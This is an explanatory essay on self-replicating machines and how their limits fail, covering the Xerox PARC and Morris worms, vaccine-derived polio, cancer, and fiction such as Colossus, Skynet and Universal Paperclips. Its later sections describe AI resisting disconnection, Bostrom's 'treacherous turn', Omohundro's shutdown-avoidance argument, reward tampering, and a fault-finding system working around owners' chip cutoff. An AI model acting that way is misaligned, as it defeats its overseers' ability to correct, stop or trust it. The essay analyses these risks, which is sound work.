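In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman accepted that self-replicating probes might be possible but argued that nobody sensible would release them. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) describes their reasoning that unchecked probes would endanger their makers and everyone else, so any civilisation that learned how to build them would also realise that it must not. On this view, the lack of evidence for alien probes is a sign of widespread caution.

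Sagan and Newman based their warning on faster growth than Tipler had assumed. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports their estimate that the descendants of a single probe could convert the galaxy's entire mass into copies within two million years. Starting with a 1,000-ton probe, this would take nearly 120 doublings, or one about every 17,000 years. The calculation has the doubling continue until all that mass is converted, but most of the galaxy's ordinary matter is inside stars, where no proposed replicator could mine it. Probes limited to planets, moons and asteroids would convert far less, though they could still ruin every planetary system they reached.

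A bigger problem with the appeal to wisdom is that every civilisation would have to be wise, because a single reckless launch would be enough to fill the galaxy. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that Jason Wright and colleagues call this kind of explanation the "monocultural fallacy". A reader of Centauri Dreams made a similar point, that people built about 55,000 nuclear weapons even though such weapons are suicidal for civilised society.

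Sagan and Newman's fear also strengthens part of Tipler's case. If limits on replication always failed eventually, even one cautious launch long ago would have ended in a runaway. The absence of any sign of replicators would then imply that nobody in the galaxy had ever launched one, or that every launch was too recent or too far away to have reached us. If limits usually hold, the galaxy could contain many small, contained fleets. Robert Freitas drew a similar distinction in 1983, arguing that the lack of visible engineering rules out only civilisations with "rapacious, cancer-like" technology.

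### The Berserker hypothesis

The Berserker hypothesis, named after the robots in Fred Saberhagen's novels, supposes that self-replicating probes did spread and that they destroy other civilisations soon after those civilisations invent radio, leaving few or none to detect. The astronomer David Brin pointed out in 1983 that this would explain the silence without requiring life or intelligence to be rare. The hypothesis needs only one civilisation to have launched such probes.

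The obvious difficulty with the killer-probe hypothesis is that humans still exist. We have been sending radio signals into space for about a century, so a probe waiting in the Solar System has had plenty of time to detect them. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2013 that even slowly replicating killer probes would very probably have reached the Earth already. The hypothesis could still be true if the probes are rare, distant or slow to respond, but each of these makes it a less complete explanation of the silence.

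The Berserker scenario also needs machines that can recognise, find and defeat civilisations. Random faults rarely add abilities, so somebody would probably have to build a fleet of Berserkers as a weapon. A defective miner might still wipe out life by taking apart a planet's surroundings, but it would take the asteroids whether or not anyone lived nearby, without waiting for a radio signal.

### Reading the silence

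The survival of the asteroid belt is some evidence against that kind of miner. If an unlimited rock-eating replicator had arrived at any time in the last four and a half billion years and doubled even once a century, it would have used up the belt in about 5,400 years. It is reasonable to conclude that no such machine has operated in the Solar System for long.

A quiet probe is much harder to rule out. People have searched only a small part of the Solar System for artefacts, and an inactive machine on an asteroid could look like any other rock. The spread might also be patchy. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues that probes would face the same survival problems as living species, which would limit their spread and could leave us with nothing to see. Copying errors might also end a line of probes before it got this far. Kipping recounts Geoffrey Landis's 1998 suggestion that some colonies stop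 expanding and leave large empty regions behind them, but he thinks this fits settlers looking for pleasant worlds better than machines that can operate on any rock.

More fundamentally, we can infer little from our own survival about how often replicators run away. If replicators had consumed the early Solar System, nobody would be here to observe it. People will always find themselves in a place that replicators have spared, whether such places are common or extremely rare.

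Kipping shows how much this could matter with a model of the whole universe. Each galaxy has a small, constant chance of producing an expanding "infection", his general term for anything that spreads and makes a region uninhabitable. The infection then moves outward at a fixed speed while space itself expands. If λ is the rate at which infections start, the fraction of galaxies filled by now is

f = 1 − e^(−kλ)

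where k depends on the speed and on when infections could first appear. Suppose they travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Half the universe would be full by now if only one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. If they travel at almost the speed of light, one in a billion is enough.

The conclusion we should draw from this depends on how we reason about our own existence. If we treat ourselves as a random sample of the observers who actually exist, we have little reason to think an almost empty universe more likely than an almost full one, because all observers live in the unfilled parts of either. Another approach is to give more weight to possible universes that contain more observers. If civilisations arise in proportion to λ and survive only in unfilled regions, their number is proportional to λe^(−kλ). This is greatest when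 kλ = 1, at which point the universe is about 63% full. Kipping stresses that philosophers haven't settled which approach is right, and his model leaves out much that would affect the answer, including how the number of stars changes over time.

So the silence doesn't show that self-replicating machines are safe. We don't know how many have ever been launched, if any, and even if many had been, the failures nearest to us would have left no one to report them.

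Distant galaxies offer a better test, because replicators could have spread there without affecting us. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, light from the regions they had changed would reach us long before they did. Astronomers could see these changes if a galaxy full of machines looks different from an ordinary one, but they haven't confirmed any such galaxy. Replicators moving at almost the speed of light would be much harder to see coming, since they would arrive soon after the first light that showed them.

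## What have real replicators done when their limits failed?

Nobody has built a self-sufficient replicating robot, so none has spread out of control. But people have released other things that copy themselves, and some of the limits on them have failed. The best-documented cases are two computer programs and a vaccine made from live virus. Cancer is a much older example, in which cells multiply inside a single body.

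These replicators have much lower closure than a mining robot, and their surroundings are full of vitamin parts. A program copies itself onto a computer that somebody else built, and a virus uses the machinery of a living cell. This makes them poor evidence of how fast a robot would spread, but much better evidence of how limits fail and what people can do about it.

### The worm at Xerox PARC

Around 1980 the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center had over 100 Alto computers on one network, many of them idle at night except for a memory test. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes worms, programs that used these idle machines by running on several at once. The part of a worm on each computer was called a segment, and it stored the number of computers the whole worm should occupy. Segments regularly sent one another status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others removed it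 from their lists and assigned one segment to replace it.

1. The segment went through the network's addresses in order, checking whether each computer was idle.
2. When it found one, it asked that computer to restart and load its program from the segment.
3. The computer loaded a copy, ran some start-up code and joined the worm.

Shoch and Hupp used worms to run an alarm clock that telephoned people, to produce animation and to test network connections between as many as 120 machines. They left out any code for writing to disk so that a worm could not damage its hosts' files.

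One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test, and in the morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon took over the computer and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that its start-up code no longer worked, but they never confirmed this.

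If they were right, the limit on the worm's size stayed intact. The worm remained below its target because each new segment crashed before it could report, and the shortfall triggered another attempt. The miner with the burnt-out receiver fails in much the same way, because it also copies itself whenever it counts too few working neighbours.

Some of the computers were behind locked doors, so nobody could switch them off by hand. Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and built in an emergency stop. A separate program sent a message that ordered every segment of the worm to stop, whatever else it was doing. All the worm's activity ceased, leaving 100 dead computers around the building. The damage was slight, since anyone who could reach a dead computer could restart it by hand.

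They later found other ways for a worm to grow too large. If someone disconnected the middle of the network cable, a worm with one segment at each end became two worms, because each segment registered the other as dead and replaced it. To prevent such errors, the researchers programmed any segment that repeatedly had trouble receiving reports to treat itself as faulty and shut down. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shrink or stop any worm that grew beyond set limits. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

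A mining fleet could repeat the original mistake. If it were instructed to keep 64 miners working, and its assembly robots began producing broken ones, it would keep digging up ore and building more broken miners. These couldn't copy themselves, so their number would grow steadily instead of doubling. The rule that shuts down a segment with poor reception would also shut down the miner whose receiver has burnt out. However, the first miner on an asteroid would receive no signals either, so it would need some other permission to start.

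The emergency stop offers only limited reassurance about robots. It worked because the faulty segments could still receive an order and act on it, which the runaway miners in the asteroid scenario do not do. The worm needed only a file transfer to copy itself, but it was much easier to contain because it could never occupy more computers than Xerox had bought. A replicator that builds its own bodies can keep multiplying until it runs short of material or energy.

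### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet, which had about 60,000 computers at the time. The worm broke into machines through flaws in two common programs, by guessing passwords, and by using connections between computers that trusted each other. The federal appeals court that ruled on his conviction said he wanted to show how weak network security was (*United States v. Morris*, 2d Cir. 1991). But the computer scientist Eugene Spafford called the motive a mystery in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), because Morris had made no statement about it.

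Morris did try to limit the worm. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and attract attention, so the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. Morris feared that administrators would program their machines to falsely answer "yes" to keep the worm out. According to the Second Circuit, he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes". He expected routine shutdowns, which typically happened every week or two, to clear away the extra copies.

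Robert Morris badly underestimated how often copies of his worm would try to infect the same computer. If a computer was shut down once a week and received seven attempts a week, his one-in-seven rule would add only one extra copy before each shutdown. In Spafford's chronology, a computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts in seven and a half hours. If one in seven had succeeded, that computer would have had about 32 copies. At the University of Utah, the number of processes waiting to run on the main network machine rose to 100 within about an hour of infection; fewer than ten was normal.

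The worm's code seems to have worked a little differently. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, analysed reconstructed versions and found that each copy made the one-in-seven choice after it had started running. One copy in seven skipped the check for other copies and took no part in later checks, which made it "immortal". The rest looked for another copy, and when two met, they exchanged random numbers to decide whether one should quit. But the loser kept running until it had made a good start on guessing passwords.

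Any error during the check also made a copy immortal, and errors were more likely on an overloaded computer, so the limit weakened as the copies multiplied. On this reading, the worm would probably have overloaded some machines even without the one-in-seven rule.

Spafford also blamed a faulty loop that he thought could make each copy infect another local machine every time it ran. This explanation is doubtful because, according to a footnote in the same analysis, another bug prevented that routine from infecting any local machines.

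The worm had no off switch. When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who anonymously posted instructions for stopping it at 3:34 a.m., but the network was so clogged that they took well over a day to get through. Meanwhile, university programmers captured copies of the worm and analysed them. By 5 a.m. a group at Berkeley had worked out some temporary defences. One was to rename the C compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. The worm began each infection by sending the target machine 99 lines of source code and relied on that machine's compiler to process them. That evening, researchers at Purdue University found that creating a directory with the same name as one of the worm's files blocked it.

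The US General Accounting Office investigated the incident for Congress. Its report, *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), found that most sites had removed the worm by the evening of 4 November, two days after its release. Stray copies were still trying to infect machines in early December. The worm destroyed no files, but it used up a great deal of computing and staff time. One researcher estimated the total loss at between $100,000 and $10 million.

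Nobody made an official count of the computers it infected, so the total is unknown. Newspapers reported 6,000, a figure that apparently came from applying an estimated 10% infection rate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to the whole Internet. Hoy and colleagues point out that other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and Spafford's figure of less than 5% also implies fewer than 3,000. The lower estimates seem better founded.

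Morris's reason for the one-in-seven rule is probably the most useful part of this story for a mining company. He weakened his own limit because he feared sabotage. A company might do the same if it worried that a rival could halt its fleet with a forged stop signal, but a mining robot that ignores some forged signals will also ignore some real ones. Morris also misjudged the reinfection rate, which is a warning that occasional failures of a limit may look harmless in a test with a few machines and become serious with thousands.

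The renamed compiler is a more encouraging example. The compiler was in effect a vitamin part, one the copies needed but couldn't make. Renaming it blocked new infections by all copies, including the immortal ones, without any copy having to obey an order. Withholding chips from a fleet that can't make them would block new robots in the same way.

The worm's speed is the part of this case that applies least to self-replicating robots. The worm reached machines across the United States in a few hours because those machines already existed and were switched on. A lunar factory that takes a year to double would have made almost no progress in the twelve hours that Berkeley needed to respond. The owners of a robot fleet would therefore have much more time, but they would have far less access to their machines than the programmers who fought the worm, who could simply unplug the infected computers.

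### The vaccine virus that regains its strength

Oral polio vaccine contains weakened live poliovirus, which multiplies in a child's gut and produces immunity, normally without causing paralysis. The child also sheds the virus, which can infect people nearby and often immunises them too. This is supposed to be safe because changes to the virus's genes make it much less able to attack nerves, and high vaccination rates leave it few people to infect.

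Where too few children have been vaccinated, the weakened poliovirus in the vaccine can keep passing from person to person. Over many months it may lose the changes that made it safe and begin to paralyse people again. In the type 2 strain, two changes among about 7,500 genetic letters account for most of the weakening. Poliovirus makes about one error each time it copies its genes, and an infected child produces billions of copies, so errors that undo one of those changes arise constantly. Selection favours the errors that also help the virus multiply in the gut.

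Vaccine-derived polioviruses still cause outbreaks regularly. *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*, by Namageyo-Funa, Greene and colleagues, reports 74 outbreaks and 672 confirmed cases of polio between January 2023 and June 2024. Precision Vaccinations (2024), a news site that summarised their findings, says the outbreaks occurred in 39 countries or areas and that 47 of the outbreaks were new.

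The response to an outbreak could start another. Health authorities removed type 2 from the routine oral vaccine in April 2016, partly to end vaccine-derived outbreaks. When type 2 outbreaks continued, the authorities had to use the weakened type 2 strain to fight them. The 2021–2022 edition of *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* explains that a campaign that reached too few children could create new vaccine-derived viruses.

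Researchers therefore redesigned the strain. The new version, novel oral polio vaccine type 2 (nOPV2), came into use in March 2021, and the World Health Organization (WHO) gave it full prequalification in December 2023, according to *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*. Ming Te Yeh, Raul Andino and colleagues described the design in 2020. They rewrote the region that contains the most important weakening change, so that undoing that change takes several copying errors instead of one. They also altered the virus's copying enzyme to make fewer errors.

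Polioviruses can exchange stretches of their genes with related viruses, so a weakened strain might replace its safe region with a dangerous one in a single step. To guard against this, nOPV2's designers also moved a signal that the virus needs for copying to the same end of its genes as the safe region. An exchange that replaces this whole end now tends to remove the copying signal too, leaving a virus that can't multiply. Von Neumann's scheme suggests that a stopping rule is easy to lose because a machine can copy itself without it. The designers of nOPV2 addressed this problem in the virus by tying its limit to its ability to copy.

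The new vaccine, nOPV2, is safer but not completely stable. Precision Vaccinations reports that people have received over a billion doses since 2021, and that outbreaks in 19 countries between January 2023 and June 2024 were linked to nOPV2 itself. These figures don't give a failure rate, because the number of outbreaks also depends on how many children each campaign missed. But they show that a limit much harder to break than the old one can still fail when there are enough copies.

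More recent figures from Africa are better. Down To Earth's *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* reports 183 poliovirus detections in the WHO's African region between January and July 2026, a third fewer than in 2024. Of these, 133 were vaccine-derived type 2. Detections may come from sewage as well as patients, so the figure isn't comparable with the 672 cases. Five countries had ended their type 2 outbreaks. As allAfrica's *Rwanda* explains, the WHO closes an outbreak only after an independent team finds that transmission has stopped, and even then the virus may return. Madagascar recently detected it again after closing an earlier outbreak.

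The vaccine has still prevented far more paralysis than it has caused, and Africa has been officially free of wild poliovirus since 2020. But ten years after the old type 2 strain was removed from routine use, health workers are still trying to eliminate its descendants, along with some descendants of the strain that replaced it.

Polio is the closest of these cases to an inherited loss of a limit. It qualifies the reassuring argument that copying errors rarely give a machine new abilities, because only a few changes separate the vaccine virus from its virulent ancestors. A mining robot could be in the same position if its builders designed an unrestricted replicator and then limited it by changing a few settings. It would be harder for copying errors to remove the limit on a robot that had never contained a chip plant.

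The virus's error rate is a poor guide to that of a robot with backup copies of its instructions. The virus can survive its errors partly because it has so little to copy. Its genes hold about 15,000 bits, while the description of the 1980 lunar seed would be roughly 18 million times longer. The infected cell supplies nearly everything else, including energy, raw materials and ribosomes. Vaccination reduces that supply by leaving the virus fewer people whose cells it can use, but an asteroid's rock can't be made immune to a robot that mines it.

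### Cancer

The body's cells also copy themselves under limits. Most divide only when they receive the right signals, stop if their DNA is badly damaged, and can divide only a limited number of times. Cancer, which kills nearly ten million people a year, develops when a line of cells loses several of these limits through mutations that daughter cells inherit.

Having several limits is a good defence and helps to explain why many people never develop cancer, but the protection is weaker than multiplying the failure rates would suggest. Suppose a cell has four limits, and each fails once in a million divisions. The chance that all four fail in the same division is one in a trillion trillion. But if losing the first limit lets a cell multiply into a million cells, one of them will probably lose the second limit when they next divide, and its descendants can then lose the third.

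The same could happen to a fleet with both a counter and a termination date. A line of machines that lost the counter would multiply until the date arrived, and each new machine would be another chance for the date limit to fail. Two limits protect much better if losing one doesn't allow any extra copying.

Unlike a mining fleet, a tumour depends on the body's blood supply for food and oxygen, so when the patient dies, the cancer almost always dies too. A few cancers have survived by spreading to new hosts. Tasmanian devils pass living tumour cells to one another by biting, and a tumour that spreads between dogs during mating has outlived its original host by thousands of years. A runaway fleet could similarly outlast its asteroid if it could travel to another.

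## How does this scenario differ from the superintelligence takeover in fiction?

The worms, viruses and cancer cells in these cases spread without planning anything. In the best-known stories about dangerous machines, a planner turns on its makers and tries to outwit them. The planner is usually a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, including planning against opponents. Fiction has also long included stories about machines that multiply, and most of those work quite differently.

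### One mind with a plan

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which became a film in 1970, is almost a pure example of the takeover story. The American government gives a computer in the Rocky Mountains irreversible control of its nuclear missiles. The computer, Colossus, detects a similar Soviet machine called Guardian and asks to be connected to it. The two soon exchange scientific theories faster than anyone can follow. When the alarmed leaders cut the link, each machine fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to shoot down the incoming one until the leaders give in and restore the link.

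In the rest of the story, Colossus and the humans try to outwit each other. Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, pretends to have an affair with a colleague so they can talk in private. Technicians secretly disable missiles during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, detonates a warhead they have tampered with and destroys Los Angeles as punishment. It tells Forbin that humanity will come to love it.

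In *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence network called Skynet becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet's operators had panicked and tried to switch it off. When the survivors are about to defeat it, Skynet sends a robot disguised as a man back in time to kill their leader's mother before he is born.

Skynet wants to exterminate people, while Colossus claims to be keeping the peace, which is roughly what its builders asked for. But each is a single mind that decides to overrule humanity, anticipates what people will do and fights any attempt to disconnect it.

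Colossus also depends on people in a way that a runaway miner would not. It can't build anything itself, so it orders Forbin to construct a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight. Human technicians service its missiles, which gives them the chance to sabotage the weapons. Because its closure is close to zero, Colossus uses threats to make people do the work it can't. A miner with full closure could do all its own work, so it would have no reason to threaten anyone.

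### A factory nobody can switch off

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" has no superintelligence. Dick's literary agency received the manuscript in October 1954, according to the website Philip K. Dick Fans. That was before John Kemeny's magazine article introduced a wide audience to self-replicating machines, although History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* suggests that von Neumann's theory may have influenced the story.

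The automatic factories in "Autofac" have a rule to shut down once their output merely duplicates what people produce for themselves. But the factories control all the equipment, so people can't produce anything, and the condition is never met. The survivors try to argue with a talking machine that one factory sends to investigate a complaint about the factory's milk. The machine can only restate the rule, and its recorded introduction includes a warning that it isn't capable of conceptual thought.

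A mining company could make the same mistake. It might tell its fleet to stop growing once other suppliers can meet the demand for metal. Without any malfunction, the fleet might then take all the accessible ore, so that no other supplier could start.

Freitas and Merkle describe the problem in "Autofac" as an overabundance of goods, but the survivors worry mainly about running out of minerals. They use that shortage to defeat the factories. They gather tungsten from tools, switches and surgical instruments and leave it in a heap midway between the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories, which are both short of it. The factories' machines fight over the heap, other factories join in, and deliveries of food and clothing stop. About a year later, the local factory is a ruin and the settlement is close to barbarism. Then two of the men find a sealed level that is still working and firing capsules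 into the air. The capsules contain microscopic machines that start building a miniature factory wherever they land.

The war has therefore made the spread worse. Each factory used to keep to its own territory, but the capsules fall at random and could land anywhere on Earth. One of the men wonders whether some might be fast enough to leave the planet.

Dick said in 1976 that he had been wondering whether fully automated factories "might begin to show the instinct for survival" found in living things. A rule to rebuild after damage would explain the capsules in the story without any instinct, and selection would favour factories with such a rule because they would leave more copies.

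### Machines that design their successors

*Second Variety* (Dick, 1953) had already described replicators much closer to Skynet. United Nations forces are losing a war with the Soviet Union until underground factories begin making "claws", small robots with spinning blades that hunt by body heat. Each UN soldier wears a wrist tab that emits radiation to disable nearby claws. The factories run without people and begin to design new types of robot.

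The new types look like people, one like a wounded soldier and another like a small boy with a teddy bear. They have lead linings, so the tabs no longer work against them. They follow soldiers back to their bunkers, get inside and let the others in. One character says the machines depend on "secrecy and speed". In the end Tasso, a robot that looks like a young woman, tricks the American Major Hendricks into giving her a rocket and directions to the Moon, where his government is hiding.

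The claws still have their original goal of killing people, but they have lost the restriction that protected their own side. This happened through redesign, not a copying error. The argument that random errors rarely add abilities to a machine therefore doesn't apply to a factory that can design a lead lining. But such a factory needs considerable intelligence, which no proposed mining robot needs.

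In "Second Variety", no single mind is in charge of the robots. Tasso, one of the robots, carries a bomb, and Hendricks realises too late that it is meant to destroy the other types. Earlier, he wonders whether the claws are a new species whose real potential will appear once there are no people left to kill. A soldier named Rudi insists that they are only machines with a job. Hendricks seems closer to the truth, because nobody gave the machines the job of fighting each other.

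### Evolution on an island, a planet and a moon

In the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958), an engineer, Cookling, deliberately sets off runaway replication. He releases a small crab-shaped robot on an uninhabited island with a supply of metal, and it builds copies that build more copies. The copies differ slightly, and Cookling expects competition for metal to breed a better weapon. When the metal runs out, the crabs take one another apart and larger ones appear, one of which kills Cookling because he has metal teeth.

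This is probably the most realistic death in any of these stories, because the crab isn't hostile to Cookling and may not even recognize him as a person. The story is also unusually realistic about supplies. Its crabs need refined metal that somebody has brought to the island, and their numbers can't keep growing after it is gone.

Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964) takes the same process much further. A spaceship's crew lands on a desert planet to find out what happened to an earlier expedition, and meets clouds of tiny metal "flies". One scientist guesses that they descend from machines that an alien ship left there millions of years ago. The machines competed, and small, simple ones that needed little energy and could gather into swarms won out over cleverer and more heavily armed ones. A single fly is almost harmless, but a cloud of them can produce a magnetic field that wipes human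 memories and computers. The crew's most powerful fighting machine fails against them. One officer concludes that, because there is nobody there to defeat, people should leave the planet alone.

Lem's idea that selection can make machines simpler fits the evidence fairly well, since some programs in Thomas Ray's simulated computer also became much shorter as they evolved. The magnetic weapon is harder to believe because it would require many coordinated changes, although millions of years would allow many more attempts than the lifetime of a mining project.

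James P. Hogan's *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983) opens about a million years ago, when radiation from an exploding star damages an unmanned alien ship designed to set up factories on other worlds. The ship lands on Saturn's moon Titan and builds faulty machines from its corrupted files. Some of these machines have incomplete instructions and can reproduce only by combining them with another machine's. Their descendants evolve into an ecology of machines, including intelligent robots with a religion.

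Of these stories, Hogan's has the opening closest to the defective asteroid miner. Its later chapters require much more luck, because a fleet with badly damaged instructions would be far more likely to produce scrap. Hogan gets around this partly by letting his machines exchange instructions, which Freitas and Merkle advise against. Their design guidelines also include encrypting a replicator's instructions so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint, which would have prevented the events of the novel.

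### Weapons that kept their purpose

Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, which first appeared in 1963, are self-replicating warships that try to destroy all life. An alien race called the Builders made them to exterminate an enemy, and the machines then exterminated the Builders too. Their bases, some as big as asteroids, manufacture more of them. A Berserker's brain uses radioactive decay to make some of its choices random, so an opponent can't predict its tactics.

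The Berserkers show little or no goal drift, since they are still doing roughly what they were built to do. The stories leave open how the Builders lost control of them. The Builders may have forgotten to exempt themselves, or a malfunction may have removed the exemption. Either would be a failed limit. A malfunction would resemble the asteroid scenario, except that the limit was on whom to kill instead of how many copies to make.

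The Berserkers were built as warships, which matters when people use them as a warning about mining robots. A warship that lost its restrictions would still have the purpose of killing and the weapons and tactics to do it, while a miner that lost its replication limit would still have mining as its purpose.

### The two pictures side by side

| | Takeover stories | Replicator stories | A runaway miner |
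|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | A mind decides to overrule or kill people | A bad rule, a weapon or inherited faults | A missing, badly set or broken limit |
| One agent or many | One | Many, often fighting each other | Many, with no shared plan |
| Intent towards people | To rule or exterminate them | None, except in the weapons | None |
| Secrecy | Both sides hide their moves | From open mining to human disguises | None, though distance may hide the growth |
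| Speed | Seconds to days | Months to millions of years | Probably years to decades |
| Bargaining | Possible, on the machine's terms | Rarely possible | Not possible |
| What stops it | Defeating the central mind | Shortages, or other machines | Shortages, or removing every faulty machine |

One of the sharpest differences is that some fictional machines bargain with people. Colossus issues demands and keeps its side of the deal when the leaders reconnect it. Even the Berserkers spare some human collaborators, whom they call "goodlife", for as long as they are useful. The owners of a runaway mining robot would have nothing to offer it, though it might accept their commands if its receiver and its checks on the sender still worked.

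A runaway fleet also has no central point of failure. Destroying Colossus would end the takeover, if anyone could reach it, but destroying nine-tenths of the fleet would set it back by only a little over three doublings, or about three years at the lunar factory's assumed rate.

Forbin's plan fails because Colossus is watching for sabotage, but a miner built only to dig and copy itself would not hide, retaliate or change its plans when its owners began to withhold its computer chips. The owners could keep trying different ways to stop the fleet, and the machines would learn nothing from the failed attempts.

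### What serves the plot

A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that self-replicating machines need not be intelligent, and that unintelligent ones would be neither malicious nor benevolent and so "much less interesting to write about". Such machines could still do harm, as the poliovirus does, although the reader thought they would be quite harmless. The reader seems right about the writing, because a seed that doubled every year would leave the asteroid belt almost untouched for decades, and very little would happen in most of a realistic novel about it.

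Fiction writers add features that the technical literature gives little reason to expect from a defective mining robot. Dick gives his robots a child's face and a teddy bear. Hogan's machines develop minds, so people can talk to them, and Lem's acquire a weapon strong enough to threaten a warship. The writers also tend to ignore closure. In "Autofac", a capsule small enough to fire from a tube holds everything needed to start a new factory, whereas the 1980 NASA team assumed a seed of 100 tons.

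The parts of the fiction that match the research are mostly the less dramatic ones. "Autofac" has a badly written stopping rule and a territorial limit that doesn't restrain the whole network. Dneprov's crabs run out of metal, Lem's machines get simpler as they compete, and Hogan's inherit damaged files. The factories in "Autofac" and Dneprov's crabs also fight one another over scarce material, much as the Nadjs expected real probes to do.

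Takeover stories include details that serve the plot. Colossus announces its demands while it still relies on people to maintain its missiles, whereas a cleverer planner would probably wait. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win. Skynet's hostility and its human-shaped robots also come more from cinema than from theory.

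The resistance to disconnection has better support. Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would, without special precautions, try to avoid being switched off, acquire resources and copy itself onto other machines, because each would help it win more games. Colossus behaves in much the same way, since it began with an order to prevent war and could not carry out that order if disconnected. The decision against humanity may therefore be the least necessary part of the fictional takeover, because a capable machine could come into conflict with people while pursuing an ordinary assignment.

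### When a mind controls the replicators

Some stories combine the two dangers. In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future says that automated factories build the machines that hunt people. The human resistance wins by destroying Skynet's defences, which suggests that the factories are no threat without Skynet.

That would be true only if the factories needed new orders from Skynet to keep running. If they instead had standing instructions to build hunting machines and more factories, destroying Skynet would remove the only system whose stop order they would accept. The survivors, like the people in "Autofac", would face factories that kept running after the war ended. Anyone fighting a superintelligence that had built replicators would also need a plan for the replicators.

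A superintelligence that used replicators as tools would also be much harder to stop than a defective fleet. It could build them without a replication limit, so it wouldn't need a fault to remove the limit. If people withheld computer chips, it might steal them, trade for them or design machines that didn't need them. It could choose a site where nobody was looking. The engineering obstacles to full closure would remain, but the superintelligence would be working to overcome them.

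However, the superintelligence could lose control of its replicators too. In *Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 browser game by Frank Lantz, the player is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It earns people's trust, takes over the Earth, turns the planet into paperclips and sends self-replicating probes into space. Some probes are then lost to "value drift" and become "drifters", which fight the probes that are still loyal. The player gives the probes better abilities by granting them more trust, but this also makes them drift faster.

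The link between trust and drift makes the game more interesting to play, and nobody has measured anything like it in real replicators. The general problem is realistic, though, because an order would take at least a century to reach a probe 100 light years away, however intelligent the sender is. A superintelligence would presumably use better error correction than a mining company, but like its makers, it would still have to decide how much freedom to give machines it couldn't supervise.

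Greater intelligence might instead end expansion. David Eubanks illustrates this with a story in *Is Intelligence Self-Limiting?*, a 2012 essay that a Centauri Dreams reader copied into the site's comments. A robot at an asteroid mine can redesign itself, and it receives an internal reward, something like joy, for the ore it delivers. As it improves, it finds loopholes that give it the same reward for less ore. Eventually it learns to write the reward directly into its own circuits and no longer needs to mine. Eubanks thinks any sufficiently intelligent machine may end up like this.

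His argument applies to a machine that pursues the reward signal itself. A machine whose goal was to produce ore would have no reason to tamper with the signal, because tampering produces no ore. Replication creates a further difficulty, which Eubanks's story avoids by following a single robot. In a fleet that copies itself, a robot that spent its time generating a false reward for itself would leave no copies, and the robots that kept mining would soon outnumber it.

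## Must a system be smarter than humans to be dangerous?

Eubanks's mining robot becomes harmless as it becomes more intelligent, the opposite of what most people fear from machines. Whether a machine must be smarter than humans to be dangerous depends on what it is smart at, how much harm counts as dangerous, and whether anyone is trying to stop it.

The asteroid scenario requires only a machine that can find ore, run a furnace and repair a conveyor. A machine could do all of this very well even if it were hopeless at predicting people, and so unable to foresee that its owners would cut off its supply of chips or to prepare for that.

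Whether a system must be smarter than humans to be dangerous depends on the scale of the harm and on whether people resist. Losing one asteroid would ruin a company, and losing the whole belt would deprive every later generation of it, though neither would kill anyone directly. A fleet that nobody notices for forty years does not need to outwit anyone. It is therefore easy to argue that a system no smarter than humans could wreck an asteroid nobody was watching, but much harder to argue that it could drive humanity to extinction while people were fighting back.

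### Harm without thought

To do serious damage, a replicator must reproduce, reach the resources it needs to copy itself, and be hard to remove. Pathogens meet all three requirements without thinking. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Each patient could infect several others, almost anyone who had not been vaccinated or previously infected could catch it, and no drug could cure it.

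Thoughtless replication has also changed the whole planet. More than two billion years ago, bacteria that lived on sunlight began filling the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life that existed then. The change took many millions of years, but it required no planning.

People may be unable to get rid of a replicator even if they are much smarter than it. In 1935 officials in Queensland released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, and Australia now has an estimated 200 million toads. This closely resembles the mining scenario, since people introduced a replicator to do a job and it multiplied without doing the job.

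A mining fleet could meet the same three requirements without knowing that people exist.

### How much competence mining takes

Pathogens are an imperfect comparison, however, because a virus uses the machinery of the cell it infects, while a robot that starts from rock has to make everything itself. No human could do that alone. On this view, a runaway mining robot with little intelligence may never exist, because any machine able to sustain itself from an asteroid's raw materials would already be a better engineer than any single person.

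A system can be competent without understanding what it does. The gut bacterium *E. coli* runs more than a thousand chemical reactions using procedures that evolution settled long ago. Engineers could in principle write fixed procedures for a factory too, but they would be writing them for a place they knew poorly, without billions of years of trial and error, and the first unfamiliar clog in a furnace might stop everything. They would be strongly tempted to install a more general system that could diagnose faults nobody had listed.

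This choice would affect safety, because a general fault-finder would treat a missing delivery of chips as one more fault to work around. It might ration the chips it had, salvage some from broken machines or look for another source. It would then be working against people who were trying to cut off the fleet's supply, even though it had no goal of opposing them and might not have detected that they caused the shortage.

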